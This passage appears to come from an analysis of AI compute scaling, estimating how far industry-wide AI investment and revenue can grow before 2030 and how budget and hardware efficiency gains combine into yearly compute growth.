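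The whole industry has much less room to increase spending than a single developer does. If worldwide AI investment kept growing 70% a year, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or one sixth of what the world now pays its workers. Revenue would have to grow on a similar scale to support that investment. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic would pass $3 trillion in 2029 if it tripled three years in a row, but OpenAI's revenue has recently been flat.

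Spending growth will very likely slow before 2030 unless AI begins to replace a large part of human work, but given AI revenue, it is less likely to stop completely in 2029 than it seemed when Nesov wrote. If budgets then grew 1.2× a year and performance per dollar grew 1.4×, the computing power bought each year would grow 1.68×, and better hardware would account for 65% of that growth. At that pace, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 15 years.

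Purchases can also slow for reasons other than money. Microsoft recently cut its spending plan by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of data center capacity from other companies, so the cut may not be an early sign of a plateau.
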